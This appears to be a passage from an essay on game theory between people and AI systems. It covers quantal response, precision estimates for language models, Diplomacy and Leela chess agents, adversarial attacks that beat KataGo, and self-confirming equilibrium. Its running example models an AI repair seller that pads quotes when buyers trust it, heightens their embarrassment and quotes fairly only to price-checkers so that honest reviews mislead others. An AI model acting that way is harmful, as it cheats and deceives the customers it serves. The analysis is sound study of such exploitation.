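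In the quote game, misjudging the AI hurts a buyer more than making errors does. Take a buyer with a precision of 1 who thinks the AI picks its quotes at random. She expects a Fair quote half the time, so accepting and comparing look equally good to her and she compares 50% of the time. An exact AI that knows this pads every quote and earns 1.5, leaving her with 7. If she had the same precision but a correct belief about the AI, the AI would earn nothing.

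People may instead overestimate an AI, as did the students who guessed lower against language models than against each other. In the quote game, that mistake would do the buyer little harm, because expecting more padding leads her to compare more often.

To test the models, Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at two Californian universities play 17 small games once each. When they assumed that players' beliefs were correct, letting precision differ between players did not significantly improve the fit in any single game. Letting players underestimate each other helped more. The truncated model fitted better than ordinary quantal response equilibrium in 15 of the 17 games, but some improvement was likely because it has two adjustable numbers instead of one.

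The same students played 25 rounds of a betting game. Two players each had some private information about which of four situations they were in, and each decided whether to bet against the other. The bet was zero-sum, so players who reasoned far enough would never both agree to it. The students kept betting even after many rounds.

Players made few errors when the right choice was obvious. Those who knew they would lose bet only 5.5% of the time, and those who knew they would win bet 96.7% of the time. Ordinary quantal response equilibrium predicted 12.9% and 78.7%, because a precision low enough to explain the other bets implied too many errors here. The truncated model predicted 4.8% and 95.2%. Much of the apparent carelessness was therefore probably a failure to think through what the other player knew.

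Unsurprisingly, differences in precision mattered little among students at two selective universities. But *Homogeneity Bias* cites a 2000 experiment on two-by-two games that found evidence of such differences. Neither experiment included a gap in precision as wide as the one between a hurried buyer and an AI that checks every calculation.

### Estimates for language models

Whether an exact AI is a realistic assumption depends on how precise language models are. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted the truncated model to 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 trials of each game. They compare the models by τ, the average depth of reasoning. In their version, precision is depth multiplied by a scaling factor that they estimate separately for each game.

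OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest overall, but their scores varied greatly between games. In the basic competitive game, o1 had a τ of 4.74 and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.08. In the basic game that mixed cooperation and competition, o1 had 0.14 and DeepSeek-R1 had 2.72. Asking models to reason step by step raised some scores and lowered others. Jia and colleagues compared the models with people in only one game, where 17 of the model set-ups scored higher than the human subjects.

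A low score doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning. In a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula treats every act of cooperation as an error. A model that cooperates on purpose, perhaps because its training favoured cooperation, therefore looks shallow or imprecise.

Another group of researchers tried to estimate λ directly. In February 2026 they had seven models play 1,855 games of four kinds, plus an auction, and published the results in March. They later found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that their software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. In a bluffing game, this affected 99.5% of Kimi K2's answers and 86% of GPT-5-mini's.

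The correction removed much of what the first version had reported. Kimi K2's estimated precision of 1.10 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma disappeared, because 78% of its answers were blanks that the software had recorded as defections. In the bluffing game, the researchers had miscalculated the equilibrium rate of bluffing on low numbers as 34% and reported that the models came close to it. The correct rate is two thirds.

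For the five models with usable answers in the bluffing game, the corrected estimates are as follows.

| Model | Estimated precision λ |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 |

Even these figures are weak evidence of how rational the models are. A single fixed rate of bluffing for each model predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did. When the researchers described the same game in plainer terms, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rose from 8% to about 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models with usable answers cooperated about nine times in ten, but the estimated precision of each was zero. The formula can't produce a cooperation rate above 50%, so the closest fit was zero precision, which represents random play, even though the models weren't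 playing randomly.

Language models choose words with a formula much like logit, in which a setting called "temperature" controls the randomness. The operator can change that setting, so an estimate of λ may partly measure the operator's choice. The models in both sets of tests are well behind the best models of late 2026. An exact AI is therefore best treated as a simplifying assumption whose consequences we can work out.

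### Can quantal response explain anything at all?

Quantal response equilibrium fits a wide range of experiments, which might be because it is right or because it is very flexible. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proved that its most general form can fit any pattern of behaviour in any game, so no data could refute that form.

Goeree and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 2. A player values the better option correctly, but her error about the worse one is +2 with 90% probability and −18 with 10% probability. The error averages zero, yet nine times in ten she thinks the worse option is worth 3 and chooses it. By changing the percentages, we can explain any choice rate.

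They reply that nobody uses the model in this form. If the errors for each option are independent and come from the same distribution, a player must choose the better of two options more than half the time. In the quote game, an error-prone buyer facing an exact AI must then compare between 50% and 80% of the time. If buyers accepted 70% of quotes from an AI that nearly always pads, the model would be wrong. The restrictions are tighter in larger games. When each player has K options, the possible predictions take up at most 1/K! of the full range, which is less than 1% for five options.

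Quantal response equilibrium has also passed a stricter test, in which its predictions used a precision estimated from a different experiment. In a pricing experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe, two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160. The lower-priced seller sold one unit, while the other had to match that price and sold less. Each seller gained by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium was for both to charge 60. When the higher-priced seller sold 80% as much as the other, prices averaged 121 and the theory predicted 128. When the higher-priced seller sold only 20% as much, prices averaged about 69 and the theory predicted 78.

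These results answer Haile and colleagues' objection for the standard versions of the model. But *M Equilibrium* (2018) reports experiments with games like matching pennies in which subjects' beliefs differed from what people chose. This contradicts quantal response equilibrium, including the version with unequal precision, because both assume correct beliefs. The problem is more serious for a person facing an AI, because she has had less chance to learn how it behaves.

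### Errors that lean one way

Logit errors are as likely to favour one option as the other when the two are equally good, but emotions often bias choices in a consistent direction. A buyer who is embarrassed to question a mechanic's honesty will accept too often, while one who is still angry about her last repair may compare too often.

Suppose embarrassment makes accepting feel worth 1 more than it is, and the buyer's precision is 1. If the AI always pads, comparing seems better by 1 instead of 2, so she compares 73% of the time. An unembarrassed buyer with a precision of 0.5 would compare just as often, and the AI earns 0.34 from either. Someone who saw only how often she compares might conclude that she was careless.

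The difference matters because the AI can gain far more from a bias than from random errors. A buyer who chooses completely at random still compares half the time, which limits the AI to 1.5. If avoiding embarrassment is worth more than 2 to a perfectly precise buyer, she always accepts, and the AI earns 4 on every repair. The AI could also increase her embarrassment, for instance by mentioning how hard the mechanics have worked, but it is less obvious how it could make her errors more random.

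A bias can also protect the buyer, somewhat as a commitment would. If distrust makes accepting feel worth 1 less to a perfectly precise buyer, the AI has to be fair 75% of the time in equilibrium, and her payoff in money rises from 8 to 8.2.

A defender of quantal response could include embarrassment in the buyer's payoffs, so that accepting would no longer be an error. This is reasonable if we can measure the embarrassment separately. If we infer it from the choices it is supposed to explain, the model can again fit almost any behavior.

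### Starting from human habits: Diplomacy

Another way to allow for consistent biases is to start from what people usually do. If people choose option a with frequency h(a), and its expected payoff is u(a), the model makes the probability of choosing it proportional to h(a) × e^(λu(a)). The model reproduces people's usual frequencies when λ is zero and gives the best response when λ is very large. If people choose every option equally often, it reduces to the ordinary logit formula.

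Suppose buyers would accept 70% of quotes out of habit alone and have a precision of 0.5. Against an AI that always pads, they compare only 54% of the time. The AI earns about 1.31 per repair, compared with 0.34 if buyers had no such habit, so the habit accounts for most of its profit.

Researchers at Meta used this approach in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players need allies to succeed, and everyone moves at the same time. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that learned entirely by playing against itself. ("No-press" means that players can't send messages.) DORA became better than any human at a two-player version, but in the full game its style was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

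The full game probably has many equilibria, much as countries can drive on the left or the right. An agent that learns alone may settle on conventions that no human follows, and then it and its neighbours misread each other's moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) introduced a new agent from the group, Diplodocus. It also improved through self-play, but a penalty kept it from moving too far from human habits. Its model of the other players let some follow those habits more closely than others, which amounts to giving players different levels of precision, with human play as the starting point.

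The group tested Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Two versions had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a measure of skill. Both versions modeled the other players as playing like people, and both finished well ahead of DORA, which played close to equilibrium against copies of itself.

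Later in 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an agent that could also converse with other players. It played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reports about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but was weak at persuasion and deception. Its advantage seems to have come mostly from choosing good moves.

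These agents started from a model of human play based on records of earlier games, so the researchers could not adjust it afterwards to fit the tournament results. A repair seller with thousands of past customers could build a similar model of buyers. But if those customers dealt with human mechanics, their behavior may be a poor guide to how people respond to a quote from an AI.

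## Zero-sum games: playing safe or exploiting a weaker opponent

An AI that best responds to a model of human play can do badly if the model is wrong. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player also has a strategy that needs no model of the opponent.

### The minimax guarantee

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and both get 0 for a tie. A player who chooses each option a third of the time wins, loses and ties equally often whatever the opponent does, so her expected payoff is 0. Her opponent can do the same, so neither player can guarantee more than 0.

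Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Each game has a value, v. One player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that limits the first player's average payoff to at most v. Any two such strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so unlike in Diplomacy, the players don't have to settle on the same equilibrium.

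The equilibrium strategy is therefore also the safe one, unlike in the quote game. A person who chooses her moves at rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die that the AI can't see can hold even the most capable AI to an average payoff of 0. She doesn't need any conjecture about the AI, which is why Brandl and Brandt find equilibrium play more compelling in zero-sum games than in any other kind.

### Ellsberg's reluctant duelist

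Daniel Ellsberg objected to this reasoning in his 1956 article "Theory of the Reluctant Duelist". *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015) explains that Ellsberg's duelist declines to follow the theory because she doubts that her adversary will play a maximin strategy. If the adversary is likely to blunder, she sees no reason to settle for the payoff that her own maximin strategy guarantees.

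In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option with equal probability, and no belief about the opponent makes it strictly better than every alternative. If the opponent also plays this way, every strategy earns 0 on average. If the opponent does anything else, some other strategy earns more than the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium strategy is useful because it protects a player who is wrong about the opponent or whose own choices would otherwise be predictable.

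The objection has no force when the safe strategy is also dominant. In an example from an American Mathematical Society column, two players each call heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if both call heads, loses 1 if both call tails, and neither wins anything if the calls differ. Calling heads always leaves the first player 1 better off than calling tails, so she has no reason to call tails, even against a very foolish opponent. Ellsberg complained that this kind of reckoning lacked excitement, but that doesn't change which call is better.

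### How much to risk

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.25 per round. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. Always playing paper is therefore better than the equal mixture only if the chance that the opponent has switched is below 20%.

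There is a better compromise. Rock earns 0 against this opponent's habit and beats scissors, so a player can add some rock as insurance.

| Strategy | Payoff per round if the habit continues | Payoff per round in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The second strategy keeps two thirds of the gain from always playing paper, with only a third of the risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the restricted Nash response, a general method for finding such compromises. The player assumes that her opponent follows the predicted habit with probability p and otherwise makes the best reply to her strategy. She then chooses the strategy that does best on average. In this example, she should play the equal mixture if p is below two thirds, the paper-and-rock mixture if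 p is between two thirds and eight ninths, and always paper if p is above that.

The right choice therefore depends on the opponent, even when the record of past rounds is the same. An AI can reasonably expect a person who favours rock to keep doing so, because people find it hard to be random. A person has less reason to expect this of a capable AI, which may be favouring rock to set a trap. Setting the trap doesn't lower the AI's expected score while the person is still using the equal mixture, because every move then does equally well on average.

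A player also has to learn the opponent's habit from limited evidence. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives an exact method for games with hidden information, such as poker, using a standard starting assumption called a Dirichlet prior. In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest version of this prior adds one to the count of each option. After 20 rounds with 10 rocks, 5 papers and 5 scissors, the estimated chance of rock is 11/23, or 48%, and the estimated payoff from playing paper is about 0.22 per round. But an opponent who chose at random would also play rock at least 10 times in 20 about 9% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the opponent's habits are fixed, so it can't detect a trap.

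### Exploiting an opponent safely

In some repeated games, a player can exploit an opponent while still playing safely, which means earning at least the game's value in expectation, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied how to do this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Ganzfried and Sandholm's strategies trade exploitation against an explicit safety allowance.

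The allowance comes from mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. Researchers call these mistakes gifts. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has none, because every option earns an average of 0 against the equilibrium strategy of playing all three equally often. A player therefore cannot safely exploit an opponent who favours rock.

Suppose that a player who fails to choose in time forfeits the round and loses 1. If the opponent does this once, the other player has received a gift of 1 and can risk losing that much. Playing paper for one round would earn her 0.25 on average if the opponent's habit continues. Using the paper-and-rock mixture for three rounds would risk the same total and earn 0.5 on average. Even if the opponent predicts her perfectly from then on, she will average at least 0 overall.

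Winning a round by luck does not count as receiving a gift. Suppose a player uses the equal mixture in the first round, then plays paper in the second if she won and the equal mixture again if she didn't. An opponent who knows this plays scissors in the second round. If the player wins the first round, she loses the second, for a total of 0. If she ties the first, her total averages 0, and if she loses it, her total averages −1. Each first-round result is equally likely, so her average total is −1/3. The plan is therefore unsafe, although it seems to risk only money she has won.

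In large games, even the guarantee is hard to obtain. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that successful programs for no-limit Texas hold 'em poker rely on simplified versions of the game and find only approximate equilibria. The paper replaces the game's value with the worst payoff the approximate strategy could receive, which is a lower floor but one a program can use.

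Learning about an opponent can also cost money. A poker player who folds keeps her cards hidden, so an opponent who wants to know how often she bluffs must sometimes pay to reach a showdown. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much hidden behaviour a player can observe without falling below the guaranteed floor. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* covers the exploitation that follows, with a method that calculates how much each planned exploit could lose against a perfect opponent and limits that risk according to the evidence.

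The advantage of a stronger player who exploits only safely therefore depends on the weaker player's mistakes, and a weaker player who can carry out an equilibrium strategy makes none that can be exploited. In rock-paper-scissors she can do this by rolling a die to choose each move, but in chess nobody can calculate the equilibrium strategy.

### Winning from a lost position

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so with perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss. A player who starts without a rook is almost certainly in a lost position. If so, all the player's moves have the same minimax value, and resigning is as good as any of them. Equilibrium reasoning therefore doesn't help the player choose a move.

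Two moves that both lose against perfect play can give very different chances against a fallible opponent. Suppose one move allows many winning replies, and a human opponent finds one of them 95% of the time. The other allows only one winning reply, which she finds 60% of the time. The second move gives a 40% chance of avoiding a loss, compared with 5% for the first.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program whose developers run "odds bots", versions that start a piece down against people. For about two years, they have been improving these bots by changing how the program models its opponent.

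Some chess programs have a setting called contempt, which makes them play as if their opponent were weaker than they are. Older programs did this by counting a draw as less than half a win, so they avoided simplifying into drawn positions. Leela's version adjusts the estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss to reflect an assumed difference in strength, so it can rate a position as promising even if it would be hopeless against an equal opponent.

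The search causes a further problem, which *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) aims to fix. Leela builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more time on the moves that look best. It normally does this for both sides, so the imagined opponent plays as well as Leela does. With a longer search, this opponent finds the answer to every trap, and Leela stops setting them.

Search-contempt weakens the imagined opponent but still searches Leela's own moves fully. Once the program has examined an opponent's position a set number of times, it freezes the proportions in which it has considered each reply, and it keeps using them even if a deeper search shows that some replies are blunders. The imagined opponent therefore makes mistakes, as in quantal response models, but specifically those of a player who has looked only briefly.

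Joshi compared the two methods in games where Leela started without its queen against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search: games won | Search-contempt: games won |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More computation eventually made Leela worse at this task with ordinary search, but it kept helping with search-contempt. Because both methods search the same number of positions, this is unusually clean evidence for the value of modelling an opponent. Against people online, search-contempt added about 150 Elo rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 70% against an opponent as strong as the earlier version.

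The developers also trained special neural networks for odds games. In the training games, Leela played with contempt switched on against a program that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The resulting version, playing without one of its knights, beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws. The best earlier result at that speed was by another program, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters.

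### Results against people

Fast games favour a computer, so slow games are a harder test for it. On 29 November 2025, a club in Jerusalem hosted games with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports the results of the games that Leela started without a rook and compares them with fast games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Most of those fast games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds per move.

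| | Slow games in Jerusalem | Fast games against top grandmasters |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' average rating | 2166 | 2714 |
| Leela's wins | 18 | 39 |
| Draws | 8 | 11 |
| Leela's losses | 5 | 9 |
| Leela's performance rating | 2321 | 2909 |

Leela performed almost 600 points worse in the slow games but still won most of them, even though it played at fast speed itself and ran up to 12 games at once on a home computer. The sample is small. Many of the players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their official ratings, which would make Leela's result more impressive.

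In principle, each of these people had a winning strategy from the first move. The minimax theorem guarantees that one exists if the position is won, but the player still has to find it. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97% for accuracy, as measured by another chess program, while some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Leela usually kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

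Leela's model of its opponents also had a drawback. The program plays as though every opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accepted these draws, although Leela would have had a good chance of beating them by playing on. Against the titled players, who tended to play on, its performance rating rose to 2417.

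In early 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs Leela Chess Zero's odds bots, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive fast games. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters tried and failed, even after Kaufman allowed slightly more time. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, eventually won by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. A second challenge, in which Leela started without either knight, opened on 21 March. Kaufman expected that winning it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength.

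These results depend partly on how little time the players have, and Kaufman thinks Leela would do noticeably worse with each minute added. But even in fast games, a missing rook is a far larger handicap than anyone would expect a player to overcome by choosing among moves with the same minimax value.

### Strong programs with exploitable weaknesses

A program can be much stronger than people and still be far from an equilibrium strategy. The usual measure of this distance is exploitability, which is how much more than the game's value the best possible opponent could earn against the program. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. Idealised versions of self-play converge to equilibrium, but a superhuman program trained by self-play may still be exploitable.

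Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this hope was misplaced. They trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version.

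The attacker won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect. The attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet it was not good at Go, and ordinary amateurs could beat it. Since KataGo beat those amateurs, the three formed a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Human experts also learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

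KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation of the attack. Another attacker won 91% of games against the strongest version of KataGo from the end of 2023 by exploiting a quite different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

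In the second defence, the attacker and the defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it 81% of the time when the defender searched a moderate number of positions. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, but the weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes.

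The defences made attacks harder when the defender searched more deeply. But the programs had to learn each variation on the ring trick almost from scratch, while a person could easily handle them all. So a very strong player's average results are a poor guide to how it will do against an opponent who has studied it.

This gives the weaker player some hope, but the attackers found these weaknesses by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that didn't adapt. Someone who faces an unfamiliar AI only once can't do this, though she may be able to use a weakness that somebody else has found and published.

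### A simple rule that is hard to beat

A weaker player may be able to avoid being easily beaten without finding the opponent's weakness or calculating an equilibrium. In an experiment by Duersch et al., people played a market game against several computer programs. On average, they easily beat every program except one, which copied the move of whichever player had done better in the previous round.

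In *Unbeatable imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) worked out when an imitation rule is hard to beat in repeated games where both players have the same options and payoffs. The imitator copies the opponent's last action if it earned more than her own, and otherwise repeats her own. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, could follow this rule with one state per action. The opponent can be as clever and patient as we like and knows exactly what the imitator will do.

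The game of Chicken shows why this knowledge doesn't help much. Suppose two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If the imitator starts by swerving, the opponent can go straight and finish the round 3 points ahead. In the next round the imitator also goes straight, and the opponent can never get further ahead. The same argument works for every symmetric game with two actions. Only one of the actions can beat the other, so the imitator loses ground at most once.

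The general result concerns the difference between the players' payoffs. If the opponent plays x and the imitator plays y, the opponent's lead grows by

Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x),

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. This "relative-payoff game" is always zero-sum, even if the original game isn't, because one player's lead is the other's deficit. An opponent can increase her lead without limit if and only if the relative-payoff game contains a set of actions in which each action loses to another in the set. Rock-paper-scissors is the obvious example. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent plays paper, then scissors when the imitator copies paper, then rock, and wins every round.

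Many economic games contain no such cycle. Suppose two firms, an imitator and its opponent, each choose how much to produce. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If the opponent then raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2, and the opponent earns 12 while the imitator earns 8, a lead of 4. The imitator then copies the 6, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything. If the opponent instead raised its output in two steps, first to 5 and then to 6, it would gain leads of 3 and 1, which also total 4.

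The steps add up in this way because each firm's relative payoff is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on its own output and one that depends only on the other firm's. In *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), Duersch and colleagues show that in all games with this property, the imitator's total loss relative to the opponent never exceeds the largest possible payoff difference in a single round. Many games about contributing to a public good or sharing a natural resource also have this property.

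*Once Beaten, Never Again* gives a three-action game in which an opponent can gain 8 every three rounds, indefinitely, against a player who always copies the opponent's last action. An imitator who copies only actions that did better than her own can't be exploited this way, because she never abandons the action that beats the other two.

A player who is hard to beat can still do badly. In the market example, the opponent gains a lead of 4 only by giving up a profit of 16 in every later round. An opponent who cares about her own profit would not make that trade, but one who cares only about winning could ruin both players. A person facing an AI seller also can't simply copy it, because the two have different options and the person may not know what the AI earned.

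## Self-confirming and subjective equilibrium: false beliefs that experience does not correct

A buyer who accepts the AI's repair quote knows what she paid and that her car works again, but she may not know what the AI earned, and she still doesn't know what a fair price would have been. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) proposed a solution concept for players who know only what their own experience could have taught them.

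In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player chooses a best response to her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while the players follow their strategies. Her beliefs about what would happen if someone departed from their strategy may be false, whereas Nash equilibrium requires those to be correct too. The concept is meant for people who play a game many times and revise their beliefs as they go. If play settles down, they will know what happens in the situations that keep arising, but not what would happen in those that never arise.

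Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example about taxes. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. The citizen invests only if redistribution is low. The government gets 1.5 from high redistribution and would get 2 from low redistribution. But it believes the citizen wouldn't invest in either case, which would make low redistribution worth only 1. It therefore keeps redistribution high and never finds out that it is wrong.

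Fudenberg and Levine contrast false beliefs that lead a government to try a bad policy with those that stop it from trying a good one. The results of a bad policy give the government a reason to change its mind, but a policy it never tries produces no results, so the second kind of belief can last much longer.

### When the outcome is the same as in Nash equilibrium

High redistribution is also the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the citizen's strategy is not to invest, whatever the government does. The citizen loses nothing by this as long as the government keeps redistribution high, and the strategy makes high redistribution the government's best response.

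The same method works for any two players if everyone in the same role has the same belief, the players see how each game ends, and they know the probabilities of any chance events. We change each player's untested choices to match what the other player wrongly believes they are. Play never reaches those choices, so the payoffs stay the same and both players are still choosing best responses. Fudenberg and Levine credit this result to the economist Pierpaolo Battigalli.

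However, the two concepts explain the outcome differently. In the Nash equilibrium, the citizen would respond to low redistribution by refusing a profitable investment, and it's hard to see why. In the self-confirming equilibrium, the government is mistaken, so good evidence about investment would change its policy.

With three or more players, outcomes can differ from those of Nash equilibrium because two players may disagree about what a third would do, or one may believe that the others' untested choices are correlated. With two players, outcomes can differ if the players have to learn the probabilities of chance events, or if people in the same role hold different beliefs.

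Buyers are likely to hold different beliefs when one AI deals with many of them. Suppose each buyer can pay the quoted price, for a payoff of 6, or ask for a discount. If she asks, the AI can agree, which gives her 8, or withdraw the offer and charge her for the quote, which gives her 5. The AI earns more by agreeing, so it always agrees. Buyers who ask know this, but buyers who expect the AI to withdraw the offer never ask. Both groups can continue like this forever. No Nash equilibrium has this outcome, because if some buyers ask and get a discount, every buyer must know it, so all of them would ask.

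### What a player gets to see

In these examples, players see everything that happens but not what would have happened. A buyer who accepts a quote sees less than that, because she doesn't learn whether it was padded. Battigalli's conjectural equilibrium, which dates from 1987, allows for such coarse feedback. (Many economists now use the two names interchangeably.)

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) sets out the modern version. For each player, a feedback function turns everyone's actions into a message. Experience confirms a player's conjecture if, given her own action, the conjecture assigns each message its true probability. In equilibrium, each player best responds to a confirmed conjecture. More informative feedback rules out more false conjectures. The definition in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) even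 covers players who observe neither the others' actions nor their own payoffs.

Fudenberg and Kamada point out that when people make a single simultaneous choice and see the outcome each time, we should expect play to reach a Nash equilibrium if it settles down. Formenti gives two conditions that together guarantee this: what a player learns about the others must not depend on her own action, and she must be able to work out her own payoff.

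The quote game fails both conditions. The buyer learns whether the quote was padded only if she compares. If she accepts, she knows what she paid but not what the work should have cost, so she can't tell whether she got 10 or 6.

### The trusting buyer

Suppose the buyer is convinced the AI's quotes are fair. She always accepts, and the AI correctly expects this and always pads its quotes. The AI gets 4 and she gets 6, which is below her security level of 8.

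Nothing she sees contradicts her belief, because she gets a working car and a bill whether the quote is fair or padded. This is true even if she isn't certain. A buyer who starts out 60% confident will still be 60% confident after accepting a hundred padded quotes, because accepting them teaches her nothing that could lower her trust.

A false belief that quotes are padded doesn't last, because a suspicious buyer compares. The AI then quotes Fair, she sees that the quotes are fair, and after enough comparisons she starts accepting. So if the AI can see whether she compares, only two outcomes can last with a single buyer: the Nash equilibrium, in which she compares often enough to know how often the AI pads, and one in which she keeps accepting padded quotes.

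More outcomes are possible with a population of buyers, because each group sees only its own results. If fewer than 80% of buyers compare and the AI can't tell which ones do, its best strategy is to pad every quote. Buyers who compare see the padding and keep comparing, while the others don't see it and keep accepting the quotes.

| Buyers who compare | AI's average payoff | Payoff of a buyer who compares | Payoff of a buyer who accepts |
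|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – | 6 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 60% | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 80% | 0 | 8 | 6 |

The AI needs no special skill to earn these payoffs, only the knowledge that enough buyers accept, which it can learn from its own sales. Something similar seems to have happened in Anthropic's experiment with AI agents that traded belongings, where people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse deals and didn't notice.

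### What would end it

A buyer who is certain that quotes are fair would discover her mistake if she made a single comparison. But she thinks a comparison would cost her 2, so she has no reason to make one.

A buyer with some doubt might compare as an experiment. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is always fair and a 10% chance that it always pads. Accepting then seems to be worth 9.6, which is 1.6 more than comparing. If she discovers padding, she will gain 2 on every later repair. The expected benefit over n later repairs is 0.1 × 2n, so the experiment is worthwhile only if she expects more than eight of them. Someone who needs a large repair every two years would have to look more than 16 years ahead.

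An AI can make a similar mistake, but it can correct it much more cheaply. Suppose it can't see whether buyers check a price before they take a Fair quote. It may believe that they all check, and so never try a padded quote, even though they would accept one. Testing this belief with one padded quote would cost at most 1, and the AI may give thousands of quotes a week. Its greater number of chances to experiment probably matters more here than any difference in reasoning.

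Fudenberg and Levine describe the same difference between laboratory subjects and businesses. Subjects usually play a game only about ten times, so it is not worth testing offers they would not normally make. Businesses constantly see what happens when prices vary a little, so they are unlikely to keep a bad price for years because of a false belief about demand.

Outside information could also help, such as a published list of fair prices or advice from a friend who is a mechanic. Buyers could pool their experience, but this works only if some of them have compared. A thousand satisfied reviews from buyers who always accept provide no more evidence about padding than one.

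Even a true review can mislead buyers. Suppose the AI recognises people who enjoy comparing prices, and it quotes Fair only to them. They will honestly report that they checked and the price was fair, which will reassure the other buyers, whose quotes the AI pads.

Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which partial evidence misleads people in this way. Two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other. An international agency that studies these cases concludes that a country without monopolies gets no investment. But if neither country granted them, the investor would still invest in both, and the total benefit per country would be 4 instead of 3. The equilibrium would end if people learned this, but it persists because they only see what happens when one country refuses alone.

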